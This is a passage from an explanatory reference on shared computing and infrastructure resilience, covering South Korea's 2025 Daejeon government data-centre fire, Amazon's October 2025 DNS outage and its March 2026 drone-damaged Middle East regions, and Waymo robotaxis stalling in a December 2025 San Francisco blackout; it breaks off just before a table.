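Pooling worked in 2020 partly because demand fell elsewhere and much computing could wait. AI companies may be better able to postpone work than Zoom's suppliers were, because they use large numbers of processors to train new models and could pause training to answer more requests. This reserve would be large, but a company would have to interrupt its own research to release it, and could decide whether to do so and whom to serve first. Falling demand elsewhere is less likely to help. The most popular AI services are already among the largest users of AI processors, so even a doubling of their traffic would be a large increase for the whole pool. If a crisis led office workers, call centres and the public to consult the same few models, there would also be few customers whose demand was falling.

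The pandemic also left data centres, power supplies and cables undamaged. Staff could install new servers in shifts around the clock, standing six feet apart. Most AI models run in the same kinds of buildings, and often on the same clouds, so they would be just as exposed to a fire, a power cut or a software fault. The experience of 2020 is weak evidence of how a shared service would cope with any of those.

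Video services could also lower picture quality without doing much harm. An AI provider can similarly switch users to a smaller model or shorten its answers. A doctor can still talk to a patient over a slightly blurred video call, but a weaker model may give a wrong answer, and the user may not notice.

Hardware is the condition that AI services are least likely to meet, and even in 2020 it was only just available. Factory closures in China and Southeast Asia interrupted supplies just as demand rose. The problem had largely eased by the end of March, but Microsoft's finance chief told Reuters that it had delayed some spending on data centres (NDTV, 2020). Ordinary servers are also fairly interchangeable, and Teams gained capacity partly by using more types of them. A large AI model cannot simply move to whatever servers are idle, because it needs processors with enough fast memory to hold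 it, usually several linked together. Those processors are expensive, so providers have strong reasons to keep them busy and little reason to store a large number of spares.

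## The South Korean government data centre fire of 2025

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at a data centre in Daejeon, in central South Korea, that housed several hundred government systems. The lockdowns of 2020 had raised demand for shared computing without damaging the buildings, whereas the fire cut off the supply on a night of ordinary demand. The government needed 95 days to restore all the systems.

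### Ministries under one roof

The National Information Resources Service (NIRS), a state agency, runs computers for ministries and other public bodies. It opened its Daejeon centre in 2005 and rents the building from the telecoms company KT. BEST Magazine reports that the agency hosts about 1,600 systems at three sites, in Daejeon, Gwangju and Daegu, with some 40% in Daejeon. NIRS supplies the rooms, power and machines, and each ministry runs its own software on them.

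A shared centre ought to cost less than a server room in every ministry, because one building needs only one set of guards, generators and engineers. A large centre may also be more reliable than many small ones. But the three centres could not stand in for one another. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), the plan that South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) drew up after the fire, states that NIRS had no system running in two centres at once. In March 2024 one public body asked for a standby copy of a top-grade system, and NIRS refused a month later because it had not yet settled its policy on such copies.

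The fire started during work to move backup batteries from the server rooms to the basement, which was meant to prevent a fire. The batteries keep servers running when the mains power fails. A former NIRS official told the committee that the Daejeon batteries originally had their own room in the basement. NIRS put batteries in the server rooms after it introduced a shared government cloud in 2012, and bought its first lithium-ion ones in 2014. In October 2022 a fire at a private data centre in Pangyo, near Seoul, brought down KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. NIRS recognised that it ran the same risk, and in 2024 it began moving its own batteries back to the basement.

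### The fire and the restart

At about 20:15 on that Friday, a battery caught fire in a fifth-floor server room while workers were dismantling the racks. The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, published its findings in September 2026. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) describes a chain of illegal subcontracts that ended with two firms that were not registered for electrical work and had no help from the batteries' manufacturer. The workers had switched off only one of the eight battery racks (김, 2026, *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공*). The batteries stood 60 centimetres from the servers, while American safety standards call for at least 90 and a fireproof barrier (비즈한국, *Fire at the National Information Resources Service*). They were also a year past their recommended ten-year life (Lee, 2025, *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*).

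NIRS staff skipped the first steps in their fire manual, which were to cut the power to the room and bring waterproof sheets. They also asked the firefighters to hold back on water because they feared damaging the government's network. Power to the room went off at 23:02, and the firefighters began spraying at 23:13, three hours after the fire started. They had put it out completely by 18:00 on Saturday.

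The fire destroyed 96 systems. Staff shut down all the others between 02:50 and 06:20 on Saturday to protect them from the heat. Officials first counted 647 systems out of service and later raised the figure to 709, so about six in seven were offline because of the shutdown.

Restarting the systems took far longer than the Interior Ministry expected. It first thought it could restore the 96 burned systems in about two weeks, then said up to a month. NIRS had the cooling on the lower floors working by Sunday morning and began restarting systems that evening, but another fifth-floor server room was full of dust and had no power until 11 October. Eleven days after the fire, 163 of the 647 systems were running, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire': 25.2% of Paralyzed Administrative Systems Restored*. NIRS had 693 systems running in Daejeon by 14 November. It moved the other 16 to a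 cloud in its Daegu centre that it shares with private companies, and the last of them returned on 30 December. The cabinet approved 178 billion won (about $130 million) in emergency money for the recovery.

### Copies that burned and a backup centre that never opened

A standby server can take over when the main one stops. Storage replication copies only the data, so someone still has to find a machine to run the system on. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that 28 of the 647 systems (4.3%) had a standby server and 19 had storage replication. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server. For most systems, staff had to buy new equipment and restore the data by hand.

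The auditor later arrived at a slightly higher count, finding that 54 of the 709 systems had some kind of disaster recovery. NIRS managed to use it for only seven. An Interior Ministry official had said after the fire that some of these arrangements were very small or consisted only of data copies, which may explain why so few helped. For 237 systems, NIRS had kept the original data and the backup in the same server room.

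The worst loss was the G-Drive, an online store where each official could keep up to 30 gigabytes of work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup. About 191,000 officials in 74 agencies lost any files they had not also saved elsewhere. A ministry source told reporters that the drive was too large to back up. That is hard to accept, since 43 hard drives of 20 terabytes each would hold a copy, although a proper backup service would cost more than the drives. The same source said that the other 95 destroyed systems all had backups, but the auditor found that the fire agency had also permanently lost a large data collection, which NIRS had not backed up because of its size.

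The government had been planning a backup data centre in the nearby city of Gongju since 2008. It was meant to keep the state running even if the Daejeon and Gwangju centres failed at the same time, and NIRS planned to finish it by 2012. Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints... Gongju Center Opening Still Delayed* reports two repeat feasibility reviews and seven failed attempts to choose a contractor before construction began in 2019. The building was ready in May 2023. That November a network fault, covered in Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection Releases Findings*, stopped 189 government systems. The government then redesigned Gongju to run systems in parallel with the other centres, which delayed it again. It had still not opened on the night of the fire.

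Money was a large part of the reason the government still had no working second site after 17 years. The Interior Ministry's head of digital government said that budget limits had ruled out full duplication. For 2026 the ministry asked for 7.4 billion won for Gongju, and the finance ministry cut this to 4.3 billion. The cut came too late to affect the fire, but it fits the earlier pattern. Whatever the government saved by housing its systems together, it spent too little of it on a second site.

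### Getting by without the systems

Only the fallbacks that did not run through Daejeon worked. Some services at the Gwangju and Daegu centres continued. Officials lost their email as well as the G-Drive, and used private messaging apps until the government's systems returned, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Those apps ran on private companies' servers, so staff could still talk to each other, but they did not restore the G-Drive files and presumably took official business outside the government's security controls.

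The mobile identity card also stopped working, and the government complex in Seoul posted a notice that mobile passes would not open its doors. People who still carried a plastic card could use that instead.

The fire also limited what in-person counters could do. Government24, the website where people order official certificates, was down. The traditional alternative is to ask a clerk at the local community centre, but clerks use the same central systems, which the fire had disabled. They can accept an application on paper but cannot issue a certificate from a register that is offline. Post offices had the same difficulty, and at one in central Seoul the self-service machines displayed a fault notice.

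Private services could not replace functions that only the state can perform. The state's online procurement system and its system for controlling strategic goods stopped, and complaints from companies rose. Bereaved families had trouble booking cremations because the national booking site was unavailable. Parcel deliveries suffered just before Chuseok, the autumn holiday. Asia Business Daily's *Differences in Government IT System Recovery Speed* reports that recovery was uneven. The finance ministry's main systems returned early, while schools' systems worked only in part and Korea Post gave its banking services priority over the mail.

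The auditor's estimate of the damage gives some idea of how far these workarounds fell short. NIRS had valued the loss at 59.7 billion won, or 107 billion at replacement cost, counting mainly the building and equipment. The auditor commissioned a study that put the total at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), including 249.4 billion in indirect damage such as lost work files and the time lost by officials and citizens. The indirect figure depends on how the researchers valued people's time, but if it is roughly right, about 70% of the cost never appeared in the accounts of the agency that decided how much backup to keep.

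### What the auditor found

Some of the delay came from poor planning, which more hardware would not have fixed. NIRS's 2025 manual set no target times for restoring systems of different importance. After the fire, the agency started with the most heavily damaged server rooms, whatever they contained. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and 10 of those took more than four.

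한 (2026), in *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다…공공 정보시스템 등급 전면 개편*, reports that some public information systems were graded too low because they had few users, and so were restored late despite their great importance to the public.

NIRS had also refused a fire safety inspection, saying the server rooms were a security zone. 김's account of the audit dates the refusal to May 2024, while The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) puts the planned inspection five months before the fire. The auditor listed 18 breaches and asked the Interior Ministry to suspend the team leader responsible.

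### Would separate servers have done better?

Separate server rooms would have confined this fire to a few systems. South Korea's public bodies run about 15,000 systems in 1,459 facilities, so a fire in an average facility would have stopped about ten systems instead of 709. NIRS might also have let firefighters use water sooner if it had not been protecting the equipment of so many ministries at once.

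But separate rooms would probably also fail more often, judging by the ones that public bodies run now. The committee found that 69.5% of the facilities running systems in the top two grades had no separate battery room in June 2025. A survey of all 1,459 facilities in early 2026 found lithium batteries too close to other equipment at only 56, but it covered many less important sites and only that type of battery. A month after the fire, auditors at the Korea Environment Corporation, a public body, began checking its data centre and found 17 server racks drawing power from household extension strips, according to the Segye Ilbo reporter 김 (2026), in *[단독] 국정자원 불난 뒤에도…환경공단 서버 17곳 '가정용 멀티탭' 꽂아 썼다*.

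Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state company that runs the country's nuclear plants, has its own servers and did much better. It built a standby centre after an earthquake in 2016 and a typhoon in 2022, and aims to switch to it within four hours. It tests the centre by cutting all power to its head office without warning. A company representative told the committee that such drills interrupt services, so they depend on the head of the organisation being willing to allow them.

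NIRS's record did not justify putting so much in one place. It had major failures in 2023 and 2025, and it had trouble recruiting good engineers on civil service pay. Its roughly 300 officials relied on about 1,000 contractor staff. Servers of similar quality spread across many buildings would at least have failed on different days. A consolidated centre with a working second site would probably have been better than either arrangement, and the government had planned one but failed to finish it.

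### The reforms

The government has since sorted all 15,033 public systems into four grades by how much the public depends on them. The grades are as follows, with recovery targets from 한 (2026), *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다*, and backup types from the committee's plan.

| Grade | Systems | Example | Target recovery time | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 73 | Resident register | 1 hour | Two data centres running at once |
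| A2 | 157 | Police centre for city traffic information | 3–12 hours | Standby servers at another site |
| A3 | 671 | Text alerts for missing people | 1–5 days | Data replicated to another site |
| A4 | 14,132 | Agency home pages | 3 weeks | Backup copies stored elsewhere |

The systems at the top of the table cost far more to protect. The committee budgeted 212 billion won to run 13 Daejeon systems in two places at once, about 16 billion each, and 94 billion to replicate the data of 121 others, less than 1 billion each. Work on the 13 was due to begin in October 2026 and end by mid-2027. The 121 will have their data in Gongju by then, but will not have servers there until 2028. Another fire in Daejeon before 2028 would leave many of them without servers, though their data would survive.

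The new rules also require agencies to hold recovery drills, but many agencies still lack the money for the systems that the drills would test. The Financial News reporter 김 (2026), in *[단독] '국정자원 화재 잊었나'...경찰 25개 정보시스템 중 20개 재해복구 미구축*, found that 20 of the police's 25 most important systems still had no disaster recovery in October 2026, mostly for lack of funds. One of the 20 is a traffic police system in grade A1, which the police expect to cover by December 2030.

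The government intends to close the Daejeon centre by 2030. It is moving 50 systems to private clouds in 2026 and more from 2027, and the committee wants everything except classified data to follow eventually. Private operators have had to meet stricter battery rules since the Pangyo fire, and large ones can offer several sites from the start. The move still leaves many ministries dependent on a few suppliers. Commercial clouds can lose buildings too, as Amazon's did in March 2026, so an agency that rents servers at only one site will have the same weakness it had in Daejeon.

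## Amazon's cloud failures of October 2025 and March 2026

Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, can run a system in several availability zones of a region, so that if one zone fails, the others keep it running. No government system in Daejeon was set up this way before the fire there. Running in several zones was not enough protection in two failures less than five months apart. In October 2025 a software fault disrupted a whole region, and in March 2026 drones disabled two of another region's three zones.

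### An empty address record

The October failure began in Northern Virginia at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October and ended at 2:20 pm the next day. Virginia is three hours ahead, so the failure lasted through almost the whole working day on the American east coast. InfoQ (2025) calls Northern Virginia AWS's most popular region.

The fault was in the addresses of DynamoDB, a database used by many customers and by many of AWS's other services. A program reaches DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can take the request. DynamoDB has so many of these machines that software has to update the directory constantly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a program called the planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines and the share of traffic each should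 get. Three copies of a second program, the enactor, then enter the plans in the directory. They work independently in three different zones, so updates can continue if one zone fails.

An enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one already in force, but it checks only once, before it starts. That night the following happened:

1. One enactor passed the check and then met unusually long delays while updating the records.
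2. The planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second enactor applied the newest one to every record and began a clean-up, which deletes plans that are much older.
3. The slow enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and replaced the new plan with its own old one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, and every address in the record disappeared with it.

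Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes happen to act in a particular order. The deletion also prevented every enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They found the problem after 50 minutes and had restored all the addresses by 2:25 am.

Spreading a system over three zones did not help, because all three relied on the same regional record. AWS runs extra enactors to make updates more reliable, but they also made the collision possible.

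### Why recovery took eleven more hours

DynamoDB was unreachable for less than three hours, but customers had trouble starting new servers for more than eleven hours after AWS fixed DynamoDB's addresses.

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. Its management software keeps a lease on each physical server, a record that the two are in contact, and renews it every few minutes. Renewal depends on the DynamoDB database, so the leases expired one after another while DynamoDB was unreachable. Existing virtual machines kept running, but EC2 could not place new ones on servers without a lease.

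Once DynamoDB was back, the software tried to renew the leases across the whole region. Suppose, with invented figures, that it can set up 100 leases a minute and that each attempt expires after ten minutes. It can get through a queue of 1,000 servers in time, but if 5,000 are waiting, it reaches most of them after their attempts have expired. Those servers go to the back of a queue that is still too long, and from then on the software spends all its time on expired attempts and makes no progress.

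AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the lease software, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 am every server in the region had a lease again.

The first backlog caused two further problems. Each new virtual machine needs network settings, and the software that distributes them had hours of changes to catch up on. From 6:21 am it was so far behind that new machines started without a working connection. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over a customer's machines, regularly check whether each one responds. They repeatedly removed the unconnected machines from service and put them back when a check succeeded. This overloaded the checking system and triggered automatic failover, which took capacity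 in some zones out of use even though part of it was healthy. Connections failed for customers whose remaining machines could not carry the load. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic failover, and those errors stopped.

From midnight until early the next afternoon, customers could not count on adding capacity in the region. Those who asked for a new virtual machine often received an error message such as "insufficient capacity". Microsoft's European customers had seen a similar message in March 2020, when the company was short of machines. In October 2025, AWS had the machines but its software could not assign them.

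Customers who relied on adding machines on demand were in the worst position. Companies that ran few machines overnight could not add more in the morning, and companies that planned to recover by starting replacement machines could not start them. Spare machines that were already running kept running, but they cost money every day.

AWS's own services had the same difficulty. Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, lost some of its internal machines to the faulty checks and could not replace them. AWS delayed Lambda jobs that could wait so that it could serve requests that needed an immediate answer, much as Microsoft had postponed background work in 2020. Redshift, a database for analysis, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. Because no new machines were available, some customers' databases stayed unusable until the following morning.

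| AWS service | Purpose | What failed | Recovery (Pacific time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Database | New connections | 2:40 am |
| EC2 | Virtual machines | Starting new machines | 1:50 pm |
| Network Load Balancer | Spreading traffic | Some connections | 2:09 pm |
| Lambda | Programs run on demand | Some runs, and jobs waiting in queues | 2:15 pm |
| ECS, EKS and Fargate | Running packaged software | Starting new packages | 2:20 pm |
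| Connect | Call centres | Calls, chats and staff sign-in | 1:20 pm |
| Redshift | Data analysis | Queries on some databases | 4:05 am on 21 October |

Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) adds the messaging app Signal, which was down for hours, and Amazon's own music and Prime streaming services. In the call-centre failure, callers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff could not sign in. This is the most worrying entry in the table because a company whose website is down may ask customers to phone instead, but if its call centre runs on Connect, the website and phone lines can fail together.

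Some effects reached customers with nothing in Northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, Redshift users in every region who signed in with AWS's standard user accounts could not run queries, because the software looked up their details in Northern Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but a separate system then sent it wrong account data, and the site shut out legitimate customers for almost three hours. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies throughout, though changes took longer than usual to pass between the regions.

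AWS switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, test the lease software's recovery, and throttle incoming work according to the length of the queue. These measures should make a repeat of the collapse less likely, but they do not remove the dependence on DynamoDB, which is an old problem. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a September 2015 failure of the same database, also in the eastern United States, that disrupted other AWS services.

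A later failure in Tokyo, on 11 November 2026, was milder. For nearly six hours, according to AWS's status log (AWS, 2026), customers there had trouble first starting virtual machines and then connecting new ones to the network. Most of the trouble was in one zone, and AWS could direct customers to the other two.

### Two zones lost in the United Arab Emirates

The formula for spare capacity across regions also applies to zones. A service that runs in *k* equal zones and must survive the loss of *m* of them needs total capacity of *k*/(*k* − *m*) times its peak load. With three zones, surviving one loss takes 1.5 times the peak, and surviving two takes three times. A three-zone service built to survive one loss can carry only half its peak load if it loses two.

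Designing for the loss of one zone is reasonable if zones fail independently. If each of three zones is down one day in 1,000, at least two are down on the same day about three times in a million days, or once in 900 years. This calculation doesn't hold in a war, because an attacker who hits one zone may well try to hit another.

The strikes came days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran in late February 2026. According to The Stack, they were apparently the first military attack on a large cloud provider's data centre. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

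Drones hit the first site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on the afternoon of 1 March, local time, and it caught fire. The fire department cut off the mains supply and the generators. At this point the zone design worked. S3, AWS's storage service, operated normally, and AWS reported that customers who ran their systems across zones were unaffected. But other customers now needed machines in the two remaining zones. Within about five hours, AWS was warning that machines there could be slow to start and that customers might have to retry requests or choose a different type of machine.

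About 17 hours after the first strike, a second zone lost power. AWS then could not start new machines anywhere in the region, though existing ones in the third zone kept running. S3 can withstand the complete loss of one zone, but with two down, attempts to store or fetch files often failed. By 3 March AWS had changed the software so that customers could store new files and read them back. Some older files remained inaccessible until AWS could repair the buildings.

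A drone also landed near one of AWS's sites in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). This impaired one zone in the Bahrain region, which the region was designed to withstand. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026) describes another drone strike on Bahrain a few weeks later and a last reported strike in early April.

### Who could move

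AWS advised customers to move out of the Middle East, ideally to Europe. To move, a customer needed a copy of its data that it could still reach and software set up to run elsewhere. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that AWS leaves backups in other regions to the customer. Customers without such a backup had to copy their data out of the damaged region, but AWS Backup and similar services were impaired. AWS acknowledged this on 6 March in a notice quoted in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026), and said it was restoring those services first.

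Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery company in Dubai, moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and two payment companies reported significant outages.

Banks, hospitals and government agencies in the Gulf often have to keep their data inside the country. Christian writes that such customers could not legally restore their services abroad and had to wait. He names none of them, so it is unclear how many there were. A second site inside the country would satisfy the rules, but it might also have been a target in this war. Christian expects that governments may eventually have to allow backups abroad.

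Other customers moved their services, but not far enough. Kong, which sells software for managing connections between programs, had moved everything to a failover region in the Middle East by the morning of 3 March, and nearly all of it worked. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records that the company declared an indefinite outage of its Middle East service on 2 April because AWS had lost data centres there. Kong then advised customers to move to Europe, Australia, India or the United States.

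The log in MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) shows that customers had more than three weeks to move their databases out of Bahrain. MongoDB, which runs databases for its customers on AWS, still had working databases there on 2 March, and during those weeks it encouraged customers to consider other regions. On 26 March it reported that it could no longer modify the Bahrain databases. By 1 April they had stopped, and MongoDB could neither move them nor restore them from backups. Customers whose only copy was in Bahrain had no way to recover it. Those who had spread their databases over several regions from the start noticed little or nothing.

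Waiting may have looked sensible, because AWS's early estimates were short. The table gives the estimates for the UAE region.

| Date in 2026 | AWS's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours |
| 2 March | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | No recovery of data held only in the first zone hit, and no date for the rest |

AWS also took nearly 36 hours to say that drones were responsible. Its first notices described a "localized power issue", and a later one mentioned "objects that struck the data center". AWS may have had security reasons for withholding the cause, but customers deciding whether to wait or move would have wanted to know that the building was in a war zone. After 3 March AWS sent its updates directly to affected customers and posted nothing more about the UAE on its public page until 30 April. It then wrote that the region could not reliably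 support customers' applications, and it suspended the relevant charges.

On 15 September AWS gave up on restoring anything that customers had kept only in the first UAE zone or only in Bahrain. In a notice summarised in InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), AWS wrote that the damage in Bahrain was more than its multi-zone services are designed to withstand. It is still working on the other two UAE zones, including the third, which survived the first strikes but which AWS now counts as affected. It plans to replace the damaged equipment and promised news "in the coming months".

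In mid-November the status log still listed the UAE disruption as open, with more than 130 services affected, including AWS Backup, AWS Elastic Disaster Recovery and Bedrock, which customers use to rent AI models. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles have since hit the Bahrain site too.

### Cloud servers and self-run servers

AWS defends itself by pointing to its usual reliability. In its summary of the October failure, it claims a strong record of running services "with the highest levels of availability", but gives no figure for comparison.

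The October failure gives a rough benchmark for organisations that run their own servers. It lasted 14.5 hours, so a customer who lost service throughout and had no other outages that year was still up 99.83% of the time. An organisation with its own servers would have needed less than 14.5 hours of downtime that year to do better. That is possible with good equipment and engineers on call, but in a small server room that nobody visits before Monday, one part failing on a Saturday could cause that much downtime. If a region has a failure like this once in five years, the average loss is about three hours a year, which is even harder to beat.

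Published records are too incomplete to show how often such days happen. AWS commits to publishing a summary when a failure has broad and significant effects on customers, such as disabling a significant share of a service. AWS judges which failures qualify and need not report smaller ones. Private organisations seldom publish logs of their own server failures. The condition of South Korea's public server rooms suggests that many self-run sites are worse than a large cloud, but an average across poor sites doesn't show how a hospital or bank that runs its own servers well would compare.

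Whether customers of Amazon's UAE region would have been better off with their own servers depends heavily on whether they had a copy elsewhere. The region opened in 2022 and has been unable to serve customers reliably since March 2026, roughly a sixth of its life. A company that kept everything there would have done better with an ordinary server room that escaped the attacks. Most server rooms probably would have escaped, since the Revolutionary Guard said it attacked because of Amazon's support for the American military. Gathering many companies' systems into a few buildings made those buildings more attractive to attack.

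A company with a copy of its data abroad was better off on AWS than it would have been with its own servers. If a drone had hit its own server room, it would have had to buy new machines during a chip shortage, whereas on AWS it could rent them in Europe the same day. The displaced customers were presumably few compared with everyone else using the regions they moved to, as when a flood strikes ten members of a pool of 100. AWS says, without giving a figure, that most customers re-established their operations elsewhere.

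That reserve may be smaller for AI services, which cannot simply move to ordinary servers. Haranas quotes Justin Copie, who heads an AWS partner company, as saying that people don't realise how scarce the capacity for running AI models is.

InfoQ reported that after the October failure, AWS customers debated whether to spread over more regions or leave the public cloud. A second region would have helped in both failures if it was outside the Middle East and the customer had machines running there before the failure began. Leaving the cloud would have avoided the October fault, but a company with a single server room would still have had no second site.

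## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

Both of Amazon's failures left customers short of usable machines, whereas Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran short of staff. An ordinary taxi has its own driver to deal with problems on the road. Waymo's cars drive themselves and send requests for help to a pool of remote staff, each of whom helps many cars. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and cars stopped in the road.

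### How the cars get help

Waymo's remote agents advise the cars but do not drive them. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request, and the next available agent provides information or suggests a path. The software can accept or reject the advice, and the agent moves on to a request from another car.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If every car were on the road and each needed one minute of an agent's time every 43 minutes, the agents would have no free time.

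In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about the remote staff who assist their driverless vehicles. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo replied that the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds" and that cars settle most of their questions before an agent responds. Its agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and if one centre fails, its work passes automatically to the others. This protects Waymo if it loses a centre, but the other centres can absorb a jump in requests only if their agents have time to spare. All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

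### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

A fire at a substation of PG&E, the local power company, cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid robotaxi rides, that it detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, the fire department sent its first crew to the substation at 2:18 pm. The crew found a Waymo blocking traffic there and had to move it to make room for other fire engines.

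Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also asks an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo says this caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 pm it began calling some cars back because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 pm these requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions.

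An ambulance set out at 5:14 pm and came upon a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff called Waymo's emergency services hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not report what happened to the patient. At 5:32 firefighters left for a burning building near Grant Avenue, and the city told robotaxi companies to keep their cars away. A Waymo still blocked one of the fire crews. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

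Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls took more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked Waymo's chief executive by phone to take the cars off the road immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm but let passengers finish their trips. The city received the most reports about robotaxis between 6 and 8 pm. Tow-truck operators told Axios that they were moving Waymos for hours. Service resumed on Sunday, except where the power was still off.

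### Counting the stalled cars

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area and reported that cars there made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 pm. These data do not support the statement by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. SFCTA seems to have counted stops as cars. Axios put Waymo's entire San Francisco fleet at about 1,000.

Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Both accounts can be true, because even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. Some stops had other causes, since the total includes cars held up in ordinary jams. Still, the stops averaged one every 25 seconds for 11 hours, and most probably came in the evening.

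More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 by SFCTA's count, though Waymo points out that some of those cars had parked out of the way. The length of the stops matters more than their number, because a two-minute pause and a 40-minute blockage each count as one stop. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a CPUC conference in January, the company had also refused to give the number of stops, calling it a trade secret. Waymo released the number three weeks after the conference.

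SFMTA found 42 separate reports of trouble with robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymos blocked city buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes. Emergency crews moved robotaxis out of the way in at least four cases, but Waymo knew of only two. The city believes its records miss many incidents because its staff were busy. Calls to 911 were about 40% above average, and the fire department's calls were up 58%.

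SFMTA concedes that most of the extra 911 calls were unrelated to robotaxis, and that it often cannot separate the harm caused by robotaxis from the harm caused by the power cut. Its strongest evidence comes from the few incidents that dispatchers timed, which were serious.

### Why the requests came together

On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a closed road or a delivery van blocking the way. The requests average out, so a few dozen agents can look after thousands of cars, just as the small pool in the opening example could cover 100 organisations with unrelated demands. The blackout gave hundreds of cars the same problem at once. Because all the cars run the same software, a junction where one needs help is likely to be one where the others do too.

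Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. While the fleet was small, the requests took up little of the agents' time. By December 2025 Waymo had more than 2,500 cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The square-root rule from the first part of this reference suggests that a pool sized for 2,500 unrelated users copes well with a surge among up to about 50 of them, but the blackout reached 829 cars.

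Outside experts at first suspected that the power cut had taken down mobile networks and left the cars unable to reach anyone. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* listed this as one possibility, along with the cars rejecting agents' advice and Waymo managing its queue of requests badly. Waymo has since blamed a backlog of requests. Most cars eventually drove on, which fits a slow queue but would also fit a temporary loss of signal. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

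### A queue for 70 agents

The agents could have fallen behind quickly. Waymo has not disclosed how many were on duty that night, so this rough calculation uses the 70 it reported in February. It also assumes that each request takes an agent one minute and that 1,000 cars each send one request every ten minutes. At those rates, 100 requests arrive every minute and the agents answer 70, so the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After half an hour, 900 requests are waiting, which would take all 70 agents nearly 13 minutes to clear even if no more came in.

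This version is too pessimistic because it assumes that cars keep sending requests at the same rate while they wait. A car stopped at a dark junction doesn't reach any new ones. Suppose instead that each car drives for ten minutes after getting an answer before it sends another request. As cars join the queue, fewer are left to send new requests. The queue stops growing when 700 cars are driving, because they send the 70 requests a minute that the agents can handle. At that point the agents are handling 70 cars, and the other 230 are waiting, for a little over three minutes per request.

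The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions, for 1,000 cars and 70 agents.

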